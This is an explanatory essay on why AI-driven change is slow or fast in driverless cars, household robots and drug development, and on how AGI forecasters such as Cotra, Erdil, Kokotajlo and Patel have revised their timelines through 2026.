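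Waymo's cars can drive themselves, but the company still has to make the service profitable. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that the service reached 14 cities in September. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 1.53 million driverless rides in California that month, with no passenger on nearly half of the miles driven there.

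Driverless cars took much longer than promised, as critics predicted in 2015, but rare situations did not keep them off the roads. Waymo built a car that usually does something safe in an unfamiliar situation, with remote staff to help when it gets stuck, so it did not need to foresee every situation.

### Moravec's paradox

A self-driving car only has to steer, brake and accelerate without touching anything, while a household robot has to touch things all day. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox.

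Moravec used evolution to explain why seeing and moving are harder to automate than abstract thought. For hundreds of millions of years, animals that saw or moved badly tended to die young, so natural selection produced large and efficient brain circuits for both. We use these circuits without noticing any effort, so we think seeing and moving are simple. Moravec guessed that abstract thought is less than 100,000 years old. On his account, people find it hard because their brains are not well adapted to it, so a machine can overtake them more easily.

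The evidence for this explanation is mixed. AI can now prove famous theorems but still misreads pictures that most people find easy, as Moravec would have expected. But computers learned to classify photographs about a decade before they could hold a good conversation, even though vision is far older than language. Researchers had millions of labelled photographs for training. The supply of data may matter as much as the age of a skill, and robots have had very little data.

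### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, estimates how little data exists for training robots. A person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large language model. To train a robot, developers need video together with the exact movements of its motors, and the largest such collection Goldberg knew of held about one year's worth. A team had gathered it in less than a year, mostly by having people steer robots by remote control. At that rate, collecting as much data for robots as for a language model would take about 100,000 years.

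Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, also explains why two obvious shortcuts, simulation and online video, fall short. Simulation works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but badly for hands, because grip depends on tiny deformations and on friction that nobody can measure precisely. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but flat images do not record exactly where fingers were or how hard they pressed.

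Goldberg recommends putting robots to work on narrow jobs first, using conventional engineering to make them reliable, and collecting data as they work. He co-founded Ambi Robotics, which sells package-sorting machines built this way, so he has an interest in the advice. But Ambi's machines collected 22 years' worth of data in four years, and Waymo improved in much the same way. This learning through adoption works only for jobs that a robot can already do well enough to be worth using.

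The 100,000-year figure also depends on the assumptions that nobody collects data any faster and that a robot needs as much data as a language model. People clearly don't need that much. A four-year-old has been awake for about 18,000 hours, or two years, and can pick up toys in a house she has never visited. Moravec would answer that evolution gave her a head start.

### Scaling laws for robots

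Three months after Goldberg's editorial, the robotics company Generalist replied to the first assumption. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes a model trained on 270,000 hours, or 31 years, of people and machines handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces. The company was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. By April 2026, it had collected more than 500,000 hours, according to 华尔街见闻's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, a Chinese report. If the total kept doubling every six months, it would reach 100,000 years about six years after the GEN-0 announcement.

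Generalist also found that its robots improve in a regular way, as language models do. It trained models on different amounts of data, then gave each the same extra training on particular tasks, such as sorting and hanging clothes. The error in predicting the next movement followed

L = (D_c ÷ D)^α,

where D is the amount of general data and D_c and α are constants for each set of tasks. So robots face the same kind of diminishing returns as language models. The formula also has no floor for the error that no model can avoid, so it cannot hold for ever.

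A regular trend shows that more data will help robots, so data is still a limit, and Generalist went too far when it declared that robotics was no longer limited by data. A robot that predicts movements with little error may also still fail to fold a shirt, although Generalist did find that robots with more general data completed more real tasks.

Generalist found that its models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from new data, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. The company links this to Moravec's paradox and suggests that physical common sense may need more computing than abstract reasoning before it appears at all. But 7 billion parameters is small for a language model, so the experiment does not show that handling clothes takes more computing than mathematics.

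The variety of the data matters too. In 2025, Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, trained its model with and without recordings from robots in many other homes. In tests outside the training data, the robot followed instructions 94% of the time when its model had been trained on those recordings and 33% of the time when it had not.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

The best recent test of a household robot comes from the company Figure, which rented 30 homes near San Francisco that its robots had never entered. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots, running a model called Helix 2.5, completed 56% of trials. *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese account of the test, reports 237 successes in 420 attempts.

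Figure's robots had to tidy a living room, make a bed or fold towels. They had practised these chores elsewhere, but the homes, toys, towels and bedding were new. 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that Figure gave no credit for partial success. To pass the living-room chore, a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, and a trial failed if a person had to step in for safety. A robot that put away each of 14 toys with 96% reliability would clear the room only 56% of the time.

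Figure's success rate is less informative than its comparison with a second model, which had the same design and the same practice at the chores but was trained without Index, Figure's large collection of recorded human behaviour. The second model succeeded in only 9% of trials. Recordings of people can therefore teach a robot a good deal, even though people have different bodies and the recordings contain no motor commands. Index grows by about 35 minutes of experience every second, or 2,100 years every year. At that pace, Figure would need about 48 years to collect 100,000 years of experience.

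Teaching a robot a new task is also getting quicker. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* tested a newer model on ten short tasks, such as unscrewing a jar or taking money out of a wallet. After a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no change to the model's parameters, the robot succeeded 59% of the time. After five minutes of examples and brief training, it succeeded 83% of the time. In one trial, researchers had trained the robot to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush, then gave it a banana, which it used to sweep.

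Patel complained that AI needs a separate training programme for every small part of a job. A robot that can learn a task in five minutes weakens that complaint, at least for short tasks. Generalist says the improvement has not yet levelled off after eight months of continuous training.

| Task | What is unfamiliar | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse picking | Some of the goods | over 99% |
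| Simple tasks after ample practice (GEN-1, April 2026) | Little | 99% |
| Ten short tasks after five minutes of examples (GEN-1.5, August 2026) | The task | 83% |
| The same ten tasks after one demonstration | The task | 59% |
| Three household chores (Helix 2.5, September 2026) | The home and the objects | 56% |

The companies themselves measured the results in the last four rows, on tasks they chose. The warehouse figure comes from interviews that Rivière and Denain (2026) held with roboticists for *Where Autonomy Works*, an independent review from February. They found robots already handle thousands of kinds of object in warehouses, where engineers can design the building around the machine. They judged that the main obstacle outside warehouses was transfer to new places, objects and tasks, which most demonstrations did not test. The closest thing they found to a robot that assembles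 flat-pack furniture could position one type of plank while a person put in the screws.

Robots usually took 3 to 10 times as long as people, but a slow robot can still be useful if it works 20 hours a day or while its owner is out. Reliability matters more than speed, because a mistake at any step can spoil the whole chore.

Helix 2.5 closed part of the gap that Rivière and Denain had described only seven months earlier. But the robots in Figure's test still failed at nearly half their chores, so they would need someone to watch them. They haven't reached what Karpathy counts as the first nine, which is 90% reliability. Salvador notes that 1X is taking orders for a $20,000 home robot and will let owners book a remote human operator for the harder jobs.

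### Amodei's limits on intelligence

The boldest forecasts are about biology. In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works many times faster than a human. He predicts that with such an AI, biology and medicine would advance as much in 5 to 10 years as they otherwise would in 50 to 100. Those 5 to 10 years begin when the AI arrives, so nobody can test the forecast directly yet.

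Amodei names five things that limit how much extra intelligence is worth. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and one experiment often has to finish before anyone can design the next. Some fields lack data, as particle physics does when no accelerator is powerful enough to produce it. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly better than people can. Laws, habits and the need for consent restrict what anyone can do. Finally, physical laws set some absolute limits.

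Because of these limits, he expects progress to be about ten times as fast, not a thousand times. He also expects most of the limits to loosen, because an intelligent system can look for ways around them, such as a quicker experiment or a laboratory test that replaces an animal study.

He argues for a tenfold gain on the grounds that a few discoveries account for much of the progress in biology. His best example is the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Scientists first noticed the bacterial immune system it comes from in the 1980s, but took about 25 years to turn it into a general tool. More and better researchers might have seen the possibility much sooner. The example suggests that a shortage of insight sometimes delays biology even when the materials are available, though many ideas that once looked just as promising failed and have been forgotten.

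### From a protein to an approved drug

AI is already speeding up the earliest stage of drug research. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, while specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. In laboratory tests, about 11% of the designs attached to their target molecules.

Eleven per cent would be a terrible success rate for a taxi, but it is a useful one here because a test is cheap. If each design has an independent 11% chance, the chance that at least one of 20 works is

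1 − 0.89²⁰ ≈ 90%.

Specialised programs had already done about as well. In 2023, Joseph Watson and colleagues reported a success rate of 19% for their program RFdiffusion, though on different targets. The new development is that a general-purpose model can do the same work.

A protein that binds to its target is still far from a medicine. It has to reach the right tissue, last there long enough to work and do no serious harm. The target also has to matter to the disease, which a binding test can't show.

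Rentosertib, a pill for the fatal lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, shows how long the rest of drug development takes. Insilico Medicine began the project in 2019, using AI to choose both the target and the molecule, and took about 18 months to get from a target to a candidate drug. In a trial of 71 patients in China, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. Each of these groups had fewer than 20 patients, so the effect could be much smaller.

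The first patient in the final trial received a dose in September 2026, and the trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. That would be 2029 or 2030, at least ten years after the start. If AI had found the molecule in an afternoon, patients would get it at most 18 months earlier.

AI's record in later trials is modest so far. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found in 2024 that between 80% and 90% of drugs AI had helped to discover passed the first phase of human trials, which mainly tests safety, compared with roughly half of drugs in the past. Only about 40%, close to the usual rate, passed the second phase, which tests whether a drug works. Although the second figure is based on just ten drugs, it fits the idea that AI has become good at designing molecules but not yet at predicting which targets matter in people.

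### Can better drugs have shorter trials?

Amodei argues that trials are slow partly because most drugs barely work, and there is some mathematics behind this. To detect a benefit of d standard deviations (a measure of how much patients normally vary), each group in a simple trial needs about

16 ÷ d² patients.

A trial of a weak drug, with an effect size of d = 0.25, needs 256 patients per group, while a trial of a drug four times as effective needs only 16. Smaller trials are cheaper and quicker to fill.

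Kalra and Paddock's formula also applies to side effects. To be 95% confident that a serious side effect occurs in fewer than one patient in 1,000, researchers need about 3,000 patients without a case. A more effective drug does not reduce that number or shorten the follow-up. Final trials of earlier drugs for the same lung disease followed patients for 52 weeks, because the scarring develops slowly.

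The Covid-19 vaccines show how much faster medicines can be developed when governments and companies are in a hurry. Pfizer and BioNTech took about 11 months in 2020 to go from a design to an authorised vaccine, which they tested in a trial with more than 43,000 people. They saved time by running stages side by side and preparing for production before they had results. The trial also gave a clear result quickly because Covid-19 was spreading fast, and 170 participants caught it within months. Alzheimer's disease develops slowly, so a trial of a drug for it would take longer.

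AI could also increase the number of new medicines by choosing better drugs to test. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval. If AI could raise that to one in two, the same number of trials would yield five times as many medicines, even if each trial took as long as before.

Rentosertib will have spent about eight years in human trials if it wins approval on schedule. At that pace, by the end of a ten-year burst of progress, patients would have only the drugs discovered in its first two years. Amodei's forecast is therefore more plausible for laboratory discoveries than for hospital treatments, unless trials become much shorter.

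### Which delays would better AI remove?

Cars, robots and medicines have all been slow, but for different reasons.

| Source of delay | Driverless cars | Household robots | Medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing capability | Safe behaviour in unfamiliar situations, the main problem until about 2020 | Reliable handling of new objects, the main problem today | Predicting which targets matter in people |
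| Missing data | Rare situations on the road | Records of touch and movement | Measurements of disease in living people |
| Physical waiting | Miles needed to compare rare crashes | Short for chores, longer for rare accidents | Months or years of follow-up, the main delay once a good drug exists |
| Safety rules | Permits city by city, and suspensions after accidents | Few so far | Trials and review before anyone can sell the drug |

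If a perfect version of each product appeared tomorrow, proof and permission would be the only remaining causes of delay, since capability and missing training data would no longer matter. A company could show that a perfect household robot is 99% reliable by having it complete about 300 chores in a row, fewer than Figure ran in its test. With 100 perfect cars, a company could show in about eight months that they cause fewer serious injuries than human drivers, but would need 12.5 years to show the same for deaths. A perfect drug for lung scarring, ready for its final trial, would still need nearly three years.

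Better AI would therefore help household robots most and soonest, though a robot that could fall on a child would need much longer testing than one that could only drop a towel. It would shorten the delay in medicine least. Repealing the rules would not remove much of that delay either, because a careful company would still want to know whether its drug works, and would have to wait to see how the patients' lungs responded.

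## What forecasters expected and how they changed their minds

Forecasters have to weigh all these possible delays and name a date. Their judgement is useful evidence if their past forecasts were accurate and they reached their views independently.

### Measuring intelligence by the brain

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt to use the complexity of intelligence to forecast when AI could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train such an AI, and then when a developer could afford that much. Epoch AI explains that the computing estimate came from six comparisons with biology, called anchors.

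| Anchor | What training has to match |
|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation in one human brain from birth to age 32 |
| Evolution | The computation in all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons |
| Genome | A model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes |
| Neural network (three versions) | A model that computes as fast as a brain and learns from short, medium or long tasks |

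Cotra's central guess was that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, so the lifetime anchor comes to

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations,

only about ten times what OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. The evolution anchor was about 10⁴¹, which is 10¹⁷ times as much. The neural-network anchors fell in between and carried 65% of the weight. They differ because an AI that must finish a task before it learns how well it did needs more computing for each example. A ten-day task takes 86,400 times as long as a ten-second one.

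Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the results as a 10% chance of such AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, objected that brains and AI systems use computing too differently for such comparisons to help. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. In 1988, Moravec had used a similar comparison of computing power to predict human-level AI around 2010. In 2008, supercomputers reached the speed Moravec thought necessary, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky also admits predicting in 1999 that AI would surpass people by about 2020.

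Later evidence suggests that the anchors did less damage than Cotra's estimate of how fast effective compute would grow. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review from February 2026, reports that Cotra's forecast implied growth of about 3.6 times a year, while the actual figure was 10.7. The review puts the gap that developers had to close at about twelve powers of ten. At a constant rate, that takes

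12 ÷ log₁₀ 3.6 ≈ 22 years, or 12 ÷ log₁₀ 10.7 ≈ 12 years.

Cotra's own date was later than this simple sum implies, partly because the model assumed that spending would eventually grow more slowly.

Most of the error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra estimated at about 1.3 times a year instead of 3. Cotra relied mainly on a study in which the computing needed to classify images had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for general intelligence, partly because researchers couldn't work on it directly as they could on an image benchmark, and partly because it might require separate advances in vision, language and movement. This allowance for complexity made the forecast less accurate.

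The choice of anchor mattered much less. If a mind needs 1,000 times as much computing as expected, the delay is only about three years when effective compute grows 10.7 times a year. But if growth slows to a doubling each year, the same error causes a ten-year delay. Complexity therefore delays progress much more if developers still have far to go when they can no longer increase their spending so quickly.

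In his review, Scott Alexander credits Yudkowsky with expecting AI sooner than the 2050s, though the new approach Yudkowsky thought might be necessary has not appeared. Nobody has built the AI in question, so Alexander judges Cotra's date against what forecasters expect now. If today's forecasts are too early, Cotra's will look better in hindsight.

### What surveys asked

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics, for its 2025 panel on the future of AI research. Seventy-six per cent said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That is strong evidence that many researchers thought something was missing, but the question did not cover how long finding it would take. Someone could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI within five years through a new method.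 People may also disagree about whether reinforcement learning on long tasks counts as a current approach.

The wording of a survey question can change the forecast date by decades. In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others the same question about every occupation, and the date for a 50% chance was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. The forecast for tasks had been 2060 a year earlier.

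The Forecasting Research Institute has since begun surveying the same panel repeatedly. Its first results, from 2025, covered 339 computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy experts. On average, they gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026. This suggests that the panel expected slower progress in mathematics, although one early success doesn't refute a 60% forecast.

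All three surveys came before the results of autumn 2026, so they are a poor guide to what experts think now.

### Erdil's missing abilities

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, co-founders of Mechanize, made one of the most detailed cases for slow progress in an interview with Patel in April 2025. Erdil expected AI to be able to do all remote work around 2045, and Besiroglu expected it about five years sooner.

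Besiroglu counted three big abilities that AI had gained over the previous decade: playing complex games, using language, and reasoning well enough for mathematics and code. AI had gained roughly one every three years, or one for every thousandfold increase in training compute. It still seemed to lack other abilities, such as staying coherent over long projects, acting independently, and fully combining sight with language. But Besiroglu thought training compute could grow only another 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold before it took up a sizeable share of the world's output. If the old pattern held, that growth would bring only one more big ability.

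The weak point of this argument is that it relies on counting abilities, when nobody has an agreed list of them and reinforcement learning may add several at once. Besiroglu suggested testing whether an AI could finish a newly released game from the online shop Steam with no guides to learn from, which would help settle the matter. Erdil thought AI was still very far from this.

By November 2026 Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, expected AI to be able to beat any game on Steam within a year. This is a large change of mind about one obstacle. But *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives Erdil's median for full automation as 2040, only about five years earlier than the 2045 date for remote work. The two dates may be for different things, since full automation can include physical work.

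Erdil now considers limited computing and real-world data the main constraints on AI progress. In the debate, Erdil gave a 10% to 20% chance that over the next three years, with computing and data roughly fixed, AI would improve itself enough to compress about ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence so far is too weak to support a higher figure.

### Kokotajlo's return to 2027

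Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. The group became famous for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 and quickly becomes superintelligent. The group considered 2027 the most likely single year, but its members' median forecasts were later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing the scenario.

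| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The milestones differ in difficulty. An automated coder is an AI that a company would keep over all its human programmers if it had to choose. A superhuman AI researcher is harder to build, because a company would have to prefer it to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Comparing only the dates therefore understates the fall in the last three rows.

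The group's forecasts lengthened in 2025 mainly because, as Wiblin (2026) explains in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, its first model ignored how research gets harder as easy improvements run out. He says that including this added one to two years. Measured progress was also slower than the scenario predicted, at about 65% of the expected pace according to Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, who later raised the figure to 75%. They had expected a score of 85% on a version of SWE-bench by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, slightly exceeded their forecast.

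Forecasters then moved their dates earlier because programming agents had improved. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the estimate of how quickly METR's time horizon doubles from 5.5 months to 4. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. At a doubling every four months, this second change brings the forecast forward by about six months. The change was a judgement about how hard the job is, which no measurement could have confirmed. The forecast of Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

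In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecast dates only slightly earlier. Less than three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all the group's forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

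The forecasters' biggest reason for changing their date was METR's assessment of Anthropic. They calculated from it that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November, and they could not firmly conclude why the model was wrong. Such a large error is a reason to trust the model's next forecast less, whichever direction the error was in. Their new date also depends on AI having caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, which outsiders can't check.

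### Patel, Karpathy and the obstacles AI went around

Patel changed position more completely. Early in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away, mainly because models could not learn on the job. On 13 November, Patel wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

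Progress in mathematics had the greatest effect. By autumn 2026, models were making discoveries by connecting ideas from different fields. About two years earlier, Patel had asked Amodei why models that knew so much had never done this. Patel now expects automated researchers to find a way for models to learn on the job, so his forecast depends on those researchers succeeding.

Programming also changed Karpathy's mind. In October 2025, he called AI agents "slop" and thought it would take about ten years to make them work. In December, after trying newer ones, he compared them to a powerful alien tool. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, notes that developers had made no visible progress on continual learning or the other supposed obstacles. Agents had become less likely to fail at each step, until giving them a whole task was quicker than doing it oneself.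 They became useful while still lacking an ability that critics had thought necessary.

### Obstacles that fell and dates that passed

Forecasters on both sides have made bad mistakes.

| Forecast | Made in | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines will do any work a person can within 20 years (Herbert Simon) | 1965 | Missed |
| AI will reach the human level around 2010 (Moravec) | 1988 | Missed |
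| AI will read scans better than radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them (Geoffrey Hinton) | 2016 | Missed, and hospitals still need radiologists |
| AI is very far from playing an unfamiliar Steam game (Erdil) | April 2025 | AI masters small unfamiliar games, and Erdil expects the rest in 2027 |
| Agents need about ten more years (Karpathy) | October 2025 | Karpathy reversed this within two months |
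| Longer reasoning will soon make AI uneconomical (Wiblin) | January 2026 | Wiblin largely withdrew this in July |

Wiblin had argued that models were improving mainly because they used more computing on each answer. But an analysis by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, found that AI's cost on METR's tasks had stayed at about 3% of a person's. Models were reasoning for longer because the tasks were bigger. In the same July episode, Wiblin remarked that the expected renaissance in AI mathematics had not arrived. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof two months later. Litt's 2025 judgement about the Riemann hypothesis became outdated almost as quickly.

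The optimists were mostly wrong about whole jobs, because forecasters who watch an ability improve tend to forget what else the job involves. The pessimists mostly underestimated particular abilities, which is easy to do when the job itself isn't changing. Hinton's case shows how both mistakes can happen. Software did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but radiologists also examine patients, advise other doctors and take responsibility for unusual cases.

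This list collects memorable mistakes, so it is not a random sample. People quote an obstacle that AI overcame in two months far more often than one that remains. Critics said in 2025 that AI lacked human-like continual learning and good judgement about open-ended research, and both criticisms still hold.

### What is agreement worth?

In November 2026, many well-known forecasters moved their dates forward within a few weeks. That looks like strong evidence, but it would be much stronger if they had worked separately. If n forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of

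n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. Twenty people whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.9 independent ones, and adding more could never raise this above 2.

Nobody has measured the correlation between these forecasts, but it must be high. Both the AI Futures Project and Patel cited METR's report. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, helped Patel research and write the November essay. Scott Alexander, another co-author, reviewed the forecast by Cotra, who now works at METR. Patel in turn influenced others in 2025, when, according to Wiblin, his interviews about the abilities AI lacks dominated discussion in the industry.

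The same problem affects the methods within one forecast. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to obtain dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, including extrapolating the recent pace of progress, staff's reports of their own productivity and the share of research that AI does. Much of their evidence came from Anthropic. If that company is unusual, or its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, several of the methods will be wrong at once.

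Forecasters can also follow the general mood. Over 2025, the forecast date for the arrival of general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from July 2031 to November 2033. Wiblin recorded an explanation of this new caution in January 2026, but opinion had swung back toward earlier dates by the time it came out. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that people should have made a large part of November's revision months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already said how fast they were moving. Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless people slow AI down.

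Disagreement between people who have seen the same evidence shows which assumptions matter. Erdil and Kokotajlo both accept that AI is improving quickly, but they disagree about whether automated researchers could keep accelerating progress without much more computing power or real-world data. Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as low sample efficiency to "melt away" once AI does the research.

### Predictions to check in 2027

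Both men have made near-term, testable predictions. Erdil expects that by next year AI will beat any video game on Steam and control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, and thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research that year.

Anthropic has predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposes treating the prediction as clearly wrong if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't do any of several things, such as automate the vast majority of remote white-collar work.

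Erdil's predictions will do little to settle his argument with Kokotajlo, because Kokotajlo presumably expects at least as much progress. But if AI still can't finish an unfamiliar commercial game at the end of 2027, both will have underestimated the obstacles to learning outside text and code. A failure with laundry could instead be due to hardware, such as slow or fragile robot hands.

Erdil and Kokotajlo differ most on whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. In Patel's summary, Erdil gives this about a 20% chance and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Suppose Kokotajlo's figure is 60%. An observer who trusted both men equally at first should favour Kokotajlo by 3 to 1 (0.6 ÷ 0.2) if it happens, and Erdil by 2 to 1 (0.8 ÷ 0.4) if it doesn't. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2028, that would therefore count against Kokotajlo's view without refuting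 it, though a deliberate slowdown would make the result hard to interpret.
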